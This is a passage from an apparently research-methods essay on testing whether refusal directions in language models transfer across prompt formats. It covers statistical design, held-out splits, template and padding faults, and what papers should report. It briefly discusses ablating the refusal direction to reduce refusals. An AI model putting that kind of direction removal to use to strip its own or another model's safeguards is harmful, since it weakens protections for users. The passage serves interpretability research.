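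Testing prediction requires both AUROC and accuracy at the old threshold, because a shift in the baseline can change the accuracy without changing AUROC. In the second row of the toy example, if every request had its group's average value, the AUROC for harm would be 1, but the old threshold would label every harmless request harmful. Good prediction still doesn't guarantee causal transfer, as the tool experiments showed.

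The causal test should both add and remove the direction. Adding it can't increase refusal if a format already makes the model refuse every harmless test request, and removing it can't reduce refusal if the model already refuses none of the harmful ones. Borderline requests leave room for refusal to rise or fall. Tan and colleagues test seven steering strengths and fit a line to the results. Researchers could do the same with the log-odds of refusal.

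The reply measure should also have more than two categories. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts encouraging clarification raised the share of replies that asked a question from 32.3% to 47.4%. Counting every non-refusal as compliance would hide this change. Broken text needs its own category for the same reason.

To measure a layer shift, researchers should repeat the search in each format and plot the score for every layer. The distance between the two best layers can exaggerate the change when several layers score almost equally. A more useful number is the cost of keeping the old layer:

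$$\text{cost}=\max_l S_B(l)-S_B(l_A^*)$$

Here $S_B(l)$ is the score of layer $l$ in the new format, with higher scores better, and $l_A^*$ is the best layer in the old one. If the best layer shifted by ten layers but $l_A^*$ still scored almost as well as the new best layer in the new format, the shift would be weak evidence that refusal had moved.

### Sample formats as well as requests

Results from one safety prompt don't necessarily hold for others. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the first version of Mistral-Instruct complied with 65% of harmful questions without a safety prompt, and with 20%, 31% and 55% under three different safety prompts. Someone who tested only one prompt could reach very different conclusions about how much safety wording matters, depending on which one they chose.

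Adding more requests doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that average refusal varies between formats with a standard deviation of $\sigma_f$ and between requests with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$. With $K$ formats and $n$ requests, the standard error of the overall mean is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}}$$

For edited Llama-2 7B, $\sigma_f$ was about 23 points across the 12 system prompts, while 159 requests contributed an error of about 3.6 points. With one randomly chosen system prompt, the total error is about 23 points, and using ten times as many requests would barely reduce it. With 12 system prompts, the total error falls to about 7.5 points.

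In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) sampled prompt formats from a grammar of separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering. Across 53 classification tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 accuracy points. When either Llama-2 13B or Llama-2 70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the other model won by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

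Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same format doesn't make a comparison fair. This result comes from example-based classification prompts, not refusal tests, but the sampling method would work for both. Researchers should report the standard deviation as well as the gap between the best and worst formats, because that gap tends to grow as more formats are tested.

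A model usually has only one native template, so researchers can't sample from many native templates. They can instead sample small variations of it, such as a different line break, and templates borrowed from other models. They should report the two sets of results separately, because a refusal direction that fails in a badly mismatched template may still work in every format that users normally see.

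### Choose on one set and test on another

If researchers pick the highest-scoring of 24 equally good formats, and each score has an independent standard error of four points, the highest score will exceed the true value by about eight points on average. Picking the best position or layer creates the same bias, although it is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have related errors.

The test needs three separate sets of requests, one for extracting directions, one for choosing the position and layer, and one for the final test. Tan and colleagues used 40% of their data for extraction, 10% for selection and 50% for testing. *RAS* acknowledges that using the same prompts to build directions, inspect layers and score alignment can bias its measurements, although it tests behaviour on separate prompts.

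Researchers should split formats as well as requests, keeping some system prompts unused until the final test. If they select a position under five system prompts and test it on new requests under the same five, they have tested only whether the choice works for new requests. They should also report each transfer table in two versions, one with the position and layer fixed in advance and one with both chosen again for each format. A direction that fails in the first version but works in the second may have moved to another position or layer instead of disappearing.

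### Check the prompt the model receives

Software can change the format even when the experiment's written description stays the same. Researchers should print the complete sequence of token IDs before recording activations, because the same text can be encoded as different tokens.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate start token | The opening differs from the format used in training | Count the start tokens |
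| Missing assistant header | Position −1 is the end of the user's turn, and the model may continue the user's message | Print the last ten tokens |
| Silent system prompt | The "none" condition contains instructions | Decode everything before the request |
| Trailing whitespace | An extra token may take position −1 and change how the reply begins | Compare the final token IDs with the native format |
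| Padding | Position −1 may be a padding token, or the activations may change | Run the same prompt alone and in a batch |

The assistant header can also differ between two parts of one experiment. Hugging Face notes that its text-generation pipeline adds the header by default. If separate code formats the prompts for recording activations and omits the header, the researchers will record activations on a different prompt from the one that produces the replies. If the last message is from the assistant, the pipeline continues that message instead. In reasoning models, supplying the start of the answer closes the thinking block first, which also changes the position where activations are read.

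Computing the difference-in-means at each post-instruction token, at the input to the first layer, can reveal several of these faults. A clearly non-zero value suggests that some prompts end differently from others, unless the model adds position information to its embeddings. The test misses faults that affect every prompt in the same way, such as a missing header, so it doesn't replace printing the tokens.

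Padding adds extra tokens to shorter prompts so that a program can process several prompts at once. If the padding comes after the prompt, position −1 is a padding token for all but the longest prompts. Putting the padding before the prompt avoids this, but the software must also mask the padding in attention and number the positions correctly.

*Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, the full write-up of the batching comparison mentioned earlier, reports that the directions found with and without padding had a cosine similarity of 0.99 at layer 15 but only 0.69 at layer 8. The best run with padding had an average compliance score of 0.896, and the best run without it had 0.912. Both used layer 15, at slightly different strengths, so padding made little difference where the direction worked best. At layer 8, however, padding changed the direction about as much as the uneven system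 prompt did in the toy example, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of padding for an effect of format.

### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to rebuild the prompts and to see how much each choice mattered. Researchers who use lm-evaluation-harness can copy the template and system-prompt settings from the run. A full report would include:

- the complete token sequence for one harmless request in each format, with the software version and any inserted date;
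- the number of formats, how the researchers chose them and how much results varied between them;
- which requests and formats they used for extraction, selection and testing;
- scores for every candidate layer and position, including the ones that failed the filters;
- the length of each direction and the cosines between directions, with a baseline from repeated extraction in one format;
- AUROC and accuracy at the original threshold in each new format;
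- the raw effects of adding and removing each direction, with the reference point used for removal;
- the rule for identifying refusals, its agreement with human labels in each format, and the share of broken replies.
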